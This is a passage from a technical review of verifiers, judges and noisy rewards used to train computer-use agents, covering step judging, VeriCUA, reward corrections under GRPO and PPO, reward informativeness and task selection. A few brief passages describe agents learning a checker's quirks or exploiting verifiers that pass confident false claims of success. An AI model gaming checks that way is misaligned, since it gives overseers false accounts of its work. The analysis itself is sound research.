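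Judging individual steps is much harder than judging whole trajectories. Wan and colleagues built CUAStepBench, which has 278 trajectories from 177 applications and human labels for all 5,634 steps. An earlier collection, CUARewardBench, has labels for only 346 key actions, all on Ubuntu. SeekJudge-9B found 33.1% of the wrong steps in CUAStepBench, and only 44.5% of the steps it flagged were wrong. It judged whole trajectories better, with a precision of 68.6%, and recognised 80.8% of successes. These trajectories are hard for people to judge too. An independent human expert who judged them blind had a precision of 80.3% and recognised 84.1% of successes.

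### Probing the machine after the attempt

Even a thorough judge can't find evidence that the recording doesn't contain. If the invoice agent's messages are stuck in an outbox the agent never opened, no screenshot will show them. *VeriCUA* therefore gives the judge access to the machine after the agent stops. The judge can use read-only tools to take new screenshots, read files and settings, and query databases.

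VeriCUA inspects the machine before writing its rubric to find out, for instance, where an application stores its notes. Every mandatory requirement must still come from the instruction, and the judge uses what it finds on the machine only to interpret the requirement and decide where to look. This restriction addresses the apparent conflict with the Universal Verifier's rule of writing the rubric from the task alone.

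VeriCUA then picks a check, reads the result and decides what to check next. It can use the agent's own statements to decide where to look, but never as proof. To mark a requirement as met, it needs evidence from stored state, such as a file or a database record. To mark a requirement as unmet, it needs two separate checks that contradict it. If the evidence isn't enough for either verdict, VeriCUA abstains.

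The paper compares this with the last-screen judge and with a script that a model writes for each task and runs once. All three used Gemini 3 Flash, and the benchmarks' official checkers supplied the reference labels. Each cell gives α, then β. Abstentions count as fails.

| Environment | Last-screen judge | Generated script | VeriCUA | VeriCUA abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 15.4%, 30.3% | 16.9%, 15.2% | 7.7%, 12.1% | 18% |
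| OSWorld | 27.9%, 25.0% | 25.9%, 21.9% | 13.9%, 28.7% | 22% |
| ScienceBoard | 24.8%, 40.0% | 21.7%, 27.5% | 5.4%, 40.0% | 30% |

VeriCUA passed far fewer failed attempts than either baseline. In one AndroidWorld task, the user wanted one video and the agent recorded three clips. Both baselines passed the attempt, but VeriCUA found the extra clips in the phone's media store. On OSWorld and ScienceBoard, VeriCUA also rejected more successful attempts than the generated script did, and its abstentions may account for part of the difference.

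The official checkers also make mistakes. By the paper's estimate, about 18 of VeriCUA's 28 false positives on OSWorld were attempts that the official checker had wrongly failed. If so, VeriCUA's real α on OSWorld is closer to 5%.

Access to stored state explains much of the result. On AndroidWorld, VeriCUA reached a decision on 82% of attempts when it could read files and databases as well as the screen, and on 45% when it could use only the screen. The number of false positives was the same in both cases.

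VeriCUA can also work from a recording alone, but it gains much less that way. On OSReward-Hard, its accuracy with Gemini 3 Flash was 70.4%, against 57.0% for the same model in a single call. Much of that gain came from marking more attempts as failures, and D rose only from 0.30 to 0.37. On the full benchmark, its D was slightly lower than the single call's (0.73 against 0.76). VeriCUA also used about ten times as many tokens per trajectory as three simpler judges combined. A company can inspect its own accounting system but not the database behind someone else's website, so access to the machine isn't always possible.

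### Training with a judge instead of a checker

A judge can agree with people and still be a poor reward, so training agents with it is the more direct test. Wan and colleagues did this in three parts of OSWorld: the Chrome browser, the presentation program Impress and operating-system tasks. Each part had 12 to 24 training and test tasks. They trained two small models, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, with GRPO and changed only the reward.

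The comparison also included the judges CUAJudge, which checks key points against several screenshots at once, and OS-Themis, which checks a series of milestones. The table shows average success rates in percent. OSWorld's own checkers measured success in every case, including for agents trained with a judge.

| Reward | UI-TARS, training tasks | UI-TARS, test tasks | Qwen, training tasks | Qwen, test tasks |
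|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld's checkers | 46.6 | 22.9 | 56.2 | 30.2 |
| CUAJudge | 37.7 | 24.5 | 45.5 | 25.1 |
| OS-Themis | 17.6 | 22.5 | 42.8 | 25.6 |
| SeekJudge | 38.9 | 28.0 | 48.9 | 31.6 |

On test tasks, SeekJudge beat the checkers by 3.3 points on average and in five of the six combinations of model and domain. The other two judges did worse than the checkers on average over both models, so the advantage doesn't extend to judges in general.

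Wan and colleagues give a standard error of 1.15 points for the gain, but they estimated the variation between runs from only three pairs of repeated runs. Allowing for that, a 95% interval would run from about −0.4 to 7 points, which includes zero. The standard error also leaves out the uncertainty from testing on a small set of tasks. This is good evidence that a judge can match these checkers, but weaker evidence that it can beat them.

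Training with the checkers still gave higher scores on the training tasks, by more than seven points with each model. This is unsurprising, because the agents were rewarded for passing the same checks used to score them. An agent can also learn a checker's quirks, such as the need to put an invoice number in the message text, which doesn't help on new tasks with different checks. That might be why the advantage disappeared on the test tasks, though overfitting to so few tasks could have the same effect.

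SeekJudge wasn't entirely independent of the checkers. For training, Wan and colleagues used about 1,000 attempts labelled by the checkers to fit the small model that combines SeekJudge's scores. They repeated one experiment, UI-TARS on Impress, with a version that used none of those attempts. Test success was 36.5% with this version, 38.8% with the original and 30.4% with the checkers. So the checkers' labels may have helped a little, but they don't explain the whole gain in that setting.

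SeekJudge's reward also includes its step judgments, in a weak form. It adds twice the average step score to the score for the whole attempt, and GRPO then gives every step the same advantage. Wan and colleagues also tried a stronger form, in which each step gets its own advantage. For step k of an attempt, the reward was

reward for step k = reward for the whole attempt + 2 × score of step k,

and they compared it with the rewards of all steps in the group's eight attempts. A correct click in a failed attempt could then get a better advantage than the mistake that ruined it.

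This gave no consistent improvement. On Chrome, Impress and operating-system tasks, test success changed by −1.7, +1.5 and −10.0 points for UI-TARS, and by −4.9, −4.6 and +10.3 points for Qwen. One plausible reason is that the step scores were inaccurate. The judge missed two-thirds of the wrong steps, and more than half of the steps it flagged were correct, so it would often reward wrong clicks.

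## What do wrong rewards do to training, and can they be corrected?

Treating the verifier as a noisy channel helps show how its mistakes affect training. The channel takes in the true result of an attempt, 1 for success or 0 for failure, and outputs a verdict that is sometimes wrong. The simplest version assumes that the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the attempt succeeded, so the verifier passes every failed attempt with the same probability α and rejects every successful one with the same probability β.

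### Undoing the noise on average

The expected reward is then α for every failed attempt and α + D for every successful one, as in the formula given earlier:

expected observed reward = α + D × true result.

Solving for the true result gives the corrected reward:

corrected reward = (observed reward − α) ÷ D.

With α = 0.1 and β = 0.2, D is 0.7. A pass becomes 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.29, and a fail becomes −0.1 ÷ 0.7, or about −0.14. Neither number is a possible true result, but the averages equal the true results. Apart from rounding, successful attempts average 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and failed attempts average 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0.

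Dividing by D also multiplies the variance of the rewards by 1/D², which is about 2 here and would be 25 at a D of 0.2. The standard deviation and the average gap between successes and failures both grow by a factor of 1/D, so the correction doesn't change the amount of information in the rewards and can't identify which verdicts were wrong.

### Why training can survive mostly false passes

Suppose this verifier grades an agent that succeeds in 5% of its attempts. Of 1,000 attempts, 50 succeed, and the verifier passes 40 of them. It also passes 95 of the 950 that fail, so about 70% of its 135 passes are false.

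Training can still work, because a successful attempt is eight times as likely to pass as a failed one. If the false passes are random, they reward different failures each time, so their effects tend to cancel out over many updates, but they still add a lot of noise along the way. A group of eight failed attempts would give GRPO no learning signal if the verifier were perfect, but with α = 0.1 there is a 57% chance that at least one passes and causes a misleading update.

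Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out where this leads in the long run. They follow p, the probability that the model produces a wrong solution to a given task. For GRPO they derive

rate of change of p = −η × (D ÷ σ) × p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. Everything on the right except D is positive, so the sign of D decides the direction. If D is positive, wrong solutions become rarer and eventually disappear. If D is zero, p only drifts. If D is negative, failures pass more often than successes do, and training makes the model worse.

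The correction alone can't fix the last two cases. When D is zero, it divides by zero, and there is no information to recover. When D is negative, it would correctly reverse the rewards, but only someone with a good estimate of D would know to do this.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction on a model with 3 billion parameters that learned to write Python programs. They added random errors to the test results and found that accuracy rose when D was positive and fell when D was negative.

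They summarise their theory as "rate, not fate", meaning that noise changes how fast the model learns but not where it ends up, as long as D is positive. The slowdown can still be severe. With a perfect verifier, p eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time, but any false negatives slow this to 1/t. Cutting the remaining failures to a tenth then takes ten times as much training instead of about three times.

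Real training runs also stop long before the limit. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports results from the Python experiment at a D of 0.3. Accuracy was 20.8% with clean rewards, 16.0% when most errors were false negatives, and 14.6% when most were false positives. So verifiers with the same D can lead to different accuracy, and false positives seem to reduce accuracy more than false negatives.

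### GRPO cancels the correction

The correction multiplies every reward by 1/D and subtracts α/D. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean, which cancels the α/D term, and divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the 1/D factor.

In the earlier group, correction changes the rewards from 1, 0, 0 and 0 to 1.29, −0.14, −0.14 and −0.14, with a mean of 0.21 and a standard deviation of 0.62. The advantages are still +1.73 and −0.58. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) and *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) both point out that this kind of correction leaves the advantages unchanged.

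The correction cancels only if D is positive and every attempt in the group has the same α and β. If a judge were more lenient with attempts that end in a confident message, and someone had measured by how much, the correction would change some rewards more than others and would not cancel.

Noise still weakens GRPO's updates. El Mansouri and colleagues show that the expected update equals the clean one multiplied by

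D × (standard deviation of the true results ÷ standard deviation of the observed rewards).

With α = 0.1 and β = 0.2, this factor is 0.70 for a task the agent solves half the time and 0.45 for one it solves 5% of the time, so hard tasks lose more of their signal.

Smaller updates matter because training often includes a KL penalty, a term that pulls the model back towards its starting version. The penalty doesn't shrink with the reward signal, so training settles at a lower accuracy. This largely explains why El Mansouri and colleagues conclude that noise lowers the final result, while Rad and colleagues, whose main analysis has no such penalty, conclude that noise only delays it.

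El Mansouri and colleagues restore the lost strength in two ways. In GRPO, they estimate how much of the variance comes from the verifier's errors, subtract it, and divide by the standard deviation that remains. In Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, they divide every advantage by D.

The correction was tested on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with existing reward models as verifiers. α and β were measured on 1,494 labelled answers, half of which had been deliberately corrupted. In Dr. GRPO, the correction raised accuracy by 2.3 to 6.7 points, depending on the model and the verifier.

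It isn't clear how much of that gain comes from handling noise. Dividing every advantage by D has the same effect as lowering the KL penalty, which a trainer could do without measuring any error rates. In a test with artificial noise, a corrected Llama model reached 71.0%, while the same model trained on noise-free rewards reached 65.7%, so removing noise can't fully explain the corrected model's result.

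The GRPO runs by El Mansouri and colleagues also suggest that results vary a good deal by chance. Because of the cancellation, applying the correction without the variance adjustment should change nothing, yet accuracy fell by 3.7 points with one reward model and rose by 0.8 with the other. They read the fall as evidence that the variance adjustment is necessary, but ordinary variation between runs seems more likely. If so, researchers need several repeated runs before they can rely on gains of two or three points.

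### A trial with computer-use agents

Sumyk and Kosovan applied the correction to UI-TARS, an agent that works from screenshots. Their judge, the small open model Qwen2-VL-7B, got only the instruction and the final screenshot.

Sumyk and Kosovan wrote 7,560 tasks, covering 42 applications on each of three operating systems. The agent trained on two-thirds of these tasks, along with task descriptions from three existing datasets. They estimated α and β for each operating system by comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels of the agent's attempts at the remaining third.

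The training used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which gets its baseline from a second network, the critic, that predicts the reward from the current screen and the instruction. PPO doesn't compare attempts within a group, so GRPO's cancellation doesn't directly apply.

The table gives success rates in percent on three benchmarks, one per operating system. Sumyk and Kosovan trained one model for all three systems and a separate model for each.

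| Training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld (Linux) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 33.1 | 28.3 |
| Raw rewards, single model | 12.9 | 38.3 | 38.5 |
| Corrected rewards, single model | 14.4 | 40.3 | 39.9 |
| Raw rewards, separate models | 14.9 | 35.7 | 41.8 |
| Corrected rewards, separate models | 20.3 | 44.2 | 43.2 |

With separate models, training on corrected rewards raised scores by an average of 12.6 points over no training and 5.1 points over training on raw rewards. With a single model, the correction added only 1.6 points. The correction helped in all six comparisons, which is encouraging, but Sumyk and Kosovan report no repeated runs or confidence intervals.

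Most of the improvement came from training with the judge at all. The paper states in its conclusion that raw rewards slightly lowered performance on OSWorld, but its results show a gain of 10 to 13 points there.

That gain is striking because the judge was poor on Linux. The published figures imply an α of about 25% and a β of about 52%, so D was about 0.23. The gain fits Rad and colleagues' prediction that training with a weak verifier can still improve an agent as long as D is positive. Correcting the rewards would make a pass worth about 3.3 and a fail about −1.1, but would also multiply the variance by almost 20.

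A D this small is also hard to measure. There were 840 calibration tasks per operating system. If each supplied one labelled attempt, sampling error alone would leave the Linux D anywhere between about 0.16 and 0.29, so the size of the corrected rewards would be uncertain by almost a factor of two.

It is also unclear why the correction helped. Within one operating system, it again applies the same scaling and shift to every reward. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that this leaves PPO's expected update unchanged in principle, although the scale of the rewards can matter in practice. The larger rewards may simply have acted like a higher learning rate. Training on raw rewards with several learning rates would test that explanation.

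### Forward and backward corrections

Cai and colleagues designed two corrections that GRPO doesn't cancel. The backward correction uses the formula above, (observed reward − α) ÷ D. Each attempt's baseline is the average corrected reward of the other attempts in its group. The algorithm subtracts this baseline from the attempt's corrected reward, then divides the result by a fixed or slowly changing number instead of the group's standard deviation.

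The forward correction replaces the advantage with a weight that depends only on β. A pass gets a weight of +β and a fail gets −(1 − β). With β = 0.2, those are +0.2 and −0.8. The average weight is then

- for a successful attempt: 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0;
- for a failed attempt, with α = 0.1: 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, which is −D.

On average, the forward correction makes failures less likely without directly changing the probability of successes. Successes still become more likely, because the probabilities of all possible attempts add up to 1. The method doesn't require an estimate of α, and it doesn't divide by D, so a small D doesn't inflate the variance.

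The forward weight equals the raw reward minus 0.8. As Cai and colleagues note, subtracting a constant doesn't change the expected direction of the update, so any benefit must come from how the algorithm behaves on actual batches. For example, when all eight attempts at a task fail, GRPO makes no update, but the forward correction makes all eight less likely.

Cai and colleagues estimate β during training through appeals. A fast rule-based checker grades every attempt, and a small language model re-examines a random 10% of those the checker fails. Suppose the checker passes 400 of 1,000 attempts and fails 600. The language model re-examines 60 of the failures and overturns 10. At that rate, the checker wrongly failed about 100 of the 600, so β is about 100 ÷ (100 + 400), or 20%. A moving average keeps the estimate current as the model being trained changes.

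The estimate assumes that the checker's passes are all correct and that the language model decides appeals correctly. Neither assumption is safe for computer use. The invoice checker passed an agent that had marked an unpaid invoice as paid, and an appeal would not catch this error because only failing verdicts go to appeal.

Cai and colleagues tried the method on mathematics problems with four models. The table shows average percent accuracy over six benchmarks. "Appeals only" means that an overturned verdict changed the reward, with no further correction.

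| Model | Untrained | Rule checker | Language-model judge | Appeals only | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The full method beat the plain checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points. Appeals alone did worse than the checker for three of the four models, perhaps because the language model also overturned some fail verdicts that were correct. Replacing the checker with a judge was worse still, and left Llama scoring lower than it did before training.

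The forward correction also tolerates bad estimates of the error rates better than the backward correction does. When Cai and colleagues deliberately supplied the wrong rates, the forward correction's performance hardly changed. The backward correction did worse when the estimates were too high, because it divided by too small a D.

### Errors that follow a pattern

All of these formulas assume that errors depend only on whether an attempt truly succeeded, which is false for most verifiers of computer use. Suppose one in five correct invoice attempts puts the invoice number in a PDF attachment, and the checker rejects all of them. β is then 20%, as in the example, but the corrections treat these attempts the same as real failures, so the agent would still learn to stop attaching PDFs.

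Cai and colleagues describe the leftover bias as a covariance. Among attempts with the same true result, the verifier's verdicts correlate with features that the agent can make more or less common, so training pushes the agent towards features associated with passing. When the feature is one such as a confident but false claim of success, the agent can learn to exploit the verifier's error, which is a separate and more serious problem.

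Corrections may still work when error rates vary mildly with the type of answer. In one test, Cai and colleagues set β to 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others, with α at 20% throughout. Uncorrected training lowered a model's average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, while training with the backward and forward corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%, respectively. These gains are suspiciously large for methods that mostly shift and scale the rewards. Training on uncorrected rewards with the same baseline and scaling would help show how much of the gain depends on knowing the error rates.

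The corrections work less well when the errors resemble the model's own. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Zhu and Kang in which the answers stored as correct were wrong ones that the model tended to give. The forward correction failed in that experiment even when it used the true error rates.

Error rates also change during training. Sumyk and Kosovan list three possible causes: the type of task, the wording of the instruction and the agent's improvement. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a verifier without access to reference answers caught 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. It also rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest. Values of α and β measured before training could therefore be badly out of date by the end, especially for long tasks.

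Errors can also be concentrated on a few tasks. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines models that learned to program with test suites that let some wrong programs through. The share of false passes didn't grow during training in any of three model families. But close to half of the reward for programs that a stricter suite would reject went to programs with real bugs. Most of that reward was on tasks that one could identify in advance by inspecting the tests. An average α doesn't show this concentration, and repairing the worst checkers may be more useful than correcting every reward. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of the false passes.

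### Errors shared within a group

A checker that looks in the wrong database file will fail every attempt at that task, so under GRPO those attempts have no effect on the model. The error wastes compute but does no direct harm.

Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Xin that measured how often such errors occur together in groups of eight mathematics answers. The intraclass correlation was 0.53, where 0 means that errors are independent and 1 means that all eight answers get the same error. At that correlation, averaging over eight answers reduces the errors only as much as averaging over about 1.7 independent ones. Part of the correlation may arise because hard problems produce more errors.

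Errors that affect a whole group can be less damaging than scattered ones. In experiments by Plesner and colleagues, also in the survey, reversing every verdict in 15% of the groups lowered performance by less than two points, while reversing 10% of individual verdicts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. One possible reason is that when every attempt in a group failed, reversing the whole group marks them all as passes, which still produces no update, whereas reversing a single verdict rewards one failed attempt over the others.

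### How much noise is too much?

Published conclusions about wrong rewards range from "an imperfect verifier is good enough" to "noisy data is destructive". Gupta and Joshi argue that most of the disagreement comes from studying different kinds of error. The optimistic results mainly involve random errors. When Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, it reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. At 50%, where D is zero, it learned nothing. The pessimistic results come from wrong answers that match the model's own mistakes, as in Zhu and Kang's work.

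The type of error doesn't fully explain the results. In the same experiment, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed only 30% of the rewards, although D was still 0.4. El Mansouri and colleagues found that random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model and the noise level. They had switched off the clipping rule, and restoring it in a short test recovered about six points, so their setup may have exaggerated the effect of noise.

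It's also unsettled whether a trainer should choose the verifier with the highest D or the one with the fewest false passes. Rad and colleagues' theory favours D, but in their experiment false passes did more harm than false failures at the same D, which is a reason to give extra weight to the false-pass rate, α.

There is much less evidence for computer use. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model, and most of the tasks are mathematical. Gupta and Joshi overlook Sumyk and Kosovan's work and the SeekJudge experiments when they conclude that nobody has yet studied noisy verification in the training of agents. But neither of those studies varied the verifier's error rates in a controlled way, so it is still unknown how much noise a computer-use agent can tolerate.

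## How much can an agent learn from one reward?

Even a verifier that never makes a mistake gives very little feedback after each attempt. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), an agent usually receives a single pass-or-fail reward at the end of 50 to 200 steps. How informative such rewards are can be measured by the number of bits each one carries about the result, by how well they help a trainer choose between two versions of an agent, or by how fast the agent improves by training on them. A reward can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

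### Counting the bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If an agent succeeds with probability p, an error-free pass-or-fail reward carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This quantity is the reward's entropy. It is 1 bit at a success rate of 50% and only 0.29 bits at 5%, because at 5% a fail was nearly certain anyway.

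Verifier errors reduce the information further. What remains is the mutual information between the verdict and the true result, which is the entropy of the verdict minus the part that comes from the verifier's own errors:

I = H(pass rate) − p × H(β) − (1 − p) × H(α).

The earlier verifier, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.2, passes 45% of attempts when the agent succeeds 50% of the time, and each reward provides 0.99 − 0.60, or about 0.40 bits. At 5% success, it passes 13.5% of attempts, and each reward provides only about 0.09 bits. The trainer then needs about 11 attempts to get one bit of information about the true results.

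A reward with only two possible values carries at most 1 bit of information, whether the agent took five steps or 200. The screens the agent sees contain far more information, but training on the outcome alone doesn't teach the model to predict them.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* compares this with supervised learning, where a model learns to reproduce a given text and every token provides some information. In one experiment, a model trained on about 10,000 math problems with 32 attempts each, so the rewards carried at most 320,000 bits. Training a small add-on with 3 million parameters worked as well as training the whole 8-billion-parameter model, as one would expect if there is little to store.

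Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* argues that reinforcement learning (RL) is extremely inefficient. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes initially agreeing, but then finding RL's continued success hard to explain. Part of the explanation may be that some bits are more useful than others. A checker that returned a random number from 1 to 1,024 would produce 10 bits per attempt and teach the agent nothing, while one bit about whether the reminders went to the right customers would be useful.

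### Choosing between two versions

Suppose a trainer wants to know which of two versions of the invoice agent is better. If they succeed 50% and 60% of the time, each reward carries about 1 bit. With 100 attempts per version, the standard error of the difference is 7 percentage points, so the 10-point gap could easily be due to chance.

If the versions succeed 5% and 15% of the time, the rewards carry only 0.29 and 0.61 bits, but they are more useful for choosing between the versions. The results vary less, so the standard error is 4.2 points. This makes the same 10-point gap much easier to detect, and the trainer needs only about a third as many attempts for equal confidence.

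With verifier error rates of α = 0.1 and β = 0.2, both gaps shrink to 7 points, so the trainer needs about twice as many attempts for the first pair and more than three times as many for the second.

### A criterion for learning speed

Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2024), in *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, define informativeness by what happens to the learner:

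informativeness of reward R = true performance after one update with R.

The update uses R, a reward that a teacher may design within some limits, but the original reward still measures how good the updated agent is. R's usefulness also depends on the agent's current behaviour, so a reward that helps an agent early in training may be useless later.

Computing this directly would require a trial update for every candidate reward. For a simple learning algorithm, Devidze and colleagues derive an approximation that avoids this. It averages the following product over the situations s that the agent meets and the actions a that it takes:

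w(s) × π(a|s) × [A(s, a) − mean A in s] × [R(s, a) − mean R in s].

Here w(s) is how often a good target agent reaches situation s, and π(a|s) is the current agent's probability of taking action a in s. A(s, a) measures how good the action is compared with what the target agent would do. Both means are over the current agent's choices. The product is large when R is higher for actions that are better than the current agent's average, in situations the target agent often reaches.

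For example, suppose the invoice agent must choose between the right date filter and a wrong one. The wrong one costs one unit of true performance, and R pays 1 for the right one and 0 for the wrong one. If p is the chance that the agent picks the right filter, and we leave out w(s), the criterion comes to 2p²(1 − p)². That is 0.125 at p = 0.5 and 0.0045 at p = 0.05, a 28-fold drop, while the entropy falls only from 1 to 0.29 bits. An agent that rarely tries the right filter gives the reward little to reinforce. (The same factor, p²(1 − p)², appears in Rad and colleagues' formula for GRPO.)

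Devidze and colleagues prove that the number of rounds needed grows only with the number of actions in a simplified setting, where the reward is bounded and the teacher can adjust it every round. They also tested the criterion in two small navigation tasks with a delayed reward. The agent had to move through four rooms in one task and fetch a key first in the other. Agents learned faster with adaptive rewards than with the original reward or two fixed designs, averaged over 30 to 40 runs.

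Computing this criterion requires already knowing which actions are better. That is easy in a small maze but usually impossible for a computer-use agent, since a trainer who knew A(s, a) for every screen would have little need for reinforcement learning. The criterion is more useful for explaining why agents learn slowly from some rewards.

### Groups that teach nothing

GRPO learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all the same, whether they are four failed invoice attempts, eight successes or eight scores of 0.7. Its formula would divide zero by zero, so software sets the advantages to zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the rewards then have no effect on the model, though a KL penalty, if there is one, still changes it.

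For N independent attempts, the chance of a mixed group, with at least one success and one failure, is

1 − pᴺ − (1 − p)ᴺ.

With eight attempts per group, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is 99% at a success rate of 50%, but only 34% at 5%. So at 5%, about two-thirds of the groups are wasted because every attempt in them gets the same reward.

Wasted groups are common. *EP-GRPO* (2026) examined a mathematics run with eight attempts per problem and found groups with identical rewards in 59% of 16,882 training steps. The share rose from 54% early in training to 62% late. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) reports a similar upward trend for phone agents. As a model's behavior becomes less varied, it succeeds on every attempt at some tasks and fails on every attempt at others.

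Verifier errors can also produce a high share of mixed groups, so a trainer who only counts usable groups can mistake those errors for a learning signal. At 5% success, the verifier with α = 0.1 and β = 0.2 returns mixed verdicts for 69% of groups, twice as many as a perfect verifier would. More than half of those mixed groups contain no successful attempt.

### Choosing tasks of medium difficulty

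The least resource-intensive remedy is to concentrate attempts where the outcome is uncertain. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the entropy of the outcome, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures, and the number of success–failure pairs in a group all peak at a 50% success rate. A group of eight attempts has 16 such pairs with four successes, 15 with three and seven with one.

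They don't claim that every task should stay at 50% throughout training. Part of their argument also depends on the algorithm. They don't divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, so groups with mostly successes or mostly failures produce weak updates. Standard GRPO does divide, so a lone success among eight gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. The update is then as large as for a balanced group but comes mostly from one trajectory.

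Amazon AGI Lab suggests favouring tasks with success rates of roughly 30–70%. *OS-Helix* (2026) keeps a running estimate of each task's success rate and samples more often from tasks near the limit of the agent's ability. *RLAnything* (2026) has a language model rewrite desktop tasks to make them easier or harder. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) makes at least five attempts at each candidate task and selects the tasks whose attempts receive different verdicts.

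The trial attempts used for selection take time, and their results go out of date as the agent improves. With only a few attempts, selection can also miss hard tasks that the agent could learn from. An agent that succeeds at a task 5% of the time has only a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. A checker that errs at random can also make an impossible task look like one of medium difficulty.

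### More attempts, or stored successes

A trainer can also make more attempts per task. At 5% success, going from 8 attempts to 16 raises the chance of a mixed group from 34% to 56%, but reaching 99% takes 90 attempts. Some tasks are also beyond the agent's ability. *Hippo* (2026) reports that an agent solved 64% of WebArena tasks on a single attempt and 74% at least once in eight. If every task had a 64% success rate, the agent would have solved nearly all of them at least once, so many of the remaining tasks must have had success rates near zero.

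Another option is to discard the useless groups and sample again. *The Next Screenshot Knows* (2026) did this for phone agents, with at most three rounds of sampling per batch. Success rose by 2.8 points on AndroidWorld and 2.2 on AndroidLab. Each batch needed 2.69 rounds on average, although the paper reports little extra training time on its cloud system.

In 2025, Lu and colleagues tried reusing old successes instead. They first had the agent attempt each of OSWorld's 369 tasks 16 times and kept the 128 tasks it solved at least once. In training, the agent made eight attempts per task. If all eight failed, their method, ARPO, replaced a random one with a stored success on the same task. The group then had mixed rewards, so it produced an update.

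The 7-billion-parameter UI-TARS-1.5 agent scored 23.5% on OSWorld before this training, 26.0% after training with plain GRPO, and 29.9% with ARPO. These scores include the tasks it trained on. In a separate test, Lu and colleagues trained the agent on 32 of 128 tasks. Success on those 32 rose from 43.8% to 68.8% with GRPO and to 81.3% with ARPO. On the other 96, success fell from 55.2% to 52.1% with GRPO and rose to 56.3% with ARPO, a gain of one task. The stored successes mostly helped the agent with the tasks they came from.

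ARPO can't help with a task that the agent has never solved. Its stored attempts come from older versions of the model, so Lu and colleagues limit the store's size and discard the oldest attempts. If the verifier wrongly passed an attempt, ARPO may reward the same mistake repeatedly.

Zhu and colleagues reuse only the beginning of a stored attempt. They replay the first steps of a successful attempt if the agent usually fails the task, or of a failed attempt if it usually succeeds, and then let the current model continue. They don't train the model on the replayed steps. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, a 14-billion-parameter model reached the ordinary method's best score in 66 hours instead of 133. A 32-billion-parameter model also matched the ordinary method's best score sooner, but did not end with a higher one. These agents worked through text commands. Replaying clicks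 would be harder because the same screens have to reappear.

### Graded scores and written feedback

A reward with more than two values can separate attempts that pass-or-fail grading treats as equal. For example, a reward equal to the share of seven checks that an attempt passes has eight possible values and can carry up to 3 bits. If the seven checks always pass or fail together, it can carry at most 1 bit.

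Extra variation in rewards can also be meaningless. *WinDOM* (2026) trains a model to click the right part of the screen and gives higher rewards for clicks near the centre of the target, partly so that rewards still differ when every click hits. But a click near the edge of a button works just as well. If four clicks score 0.98 and four score 0.99, GRPO gives them advantages of about −1 and +1, the same as for four failures and four successes. The group now contributes to training, but it teaches the model a difference that hardly matters.

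Written feedback can contain much more information than a score, such as which button was wrong and what to try instead. *ComputerSD* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares training with such feedback to plain GRPO on desktop tasks. After each action, a second model compares the screenshots before and after, writes advice and scores the step. The agent's model then recalculates the probability of its own reasoning and action given the advice. Training favours the tokens that the advice makes more likely, but gives less weight to changes that conflict with the step's score. GRPO's outcome reward still applies, and the finished agent works without advice.

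The table shows success rates in percent. The first two columns of figures are for OSWorld-Verified, where Du and colleagues kept two categories of task out of training. WindowsAgentArena wasn't part of training either.

| Model and training | Trained categories | Held-out categories | WindowsAgentArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, no further training | 40.5 | 23.0 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, GRPO | 48.2 | 21.6 | 23.3 |
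| Qwen3-VL-8B, ComputerSD | 47.5 | 27.5 | 24.5 |
| EvoCUA-8B, no further training | 47.3 | 31.6 | 24.4 |
| EvoCUA-8B, GRPO | 52.2 | 30.2 | 24.2 |
| EvoCUA-8B, ComputerSD | 55.7 | 35.4 | 27.8 |

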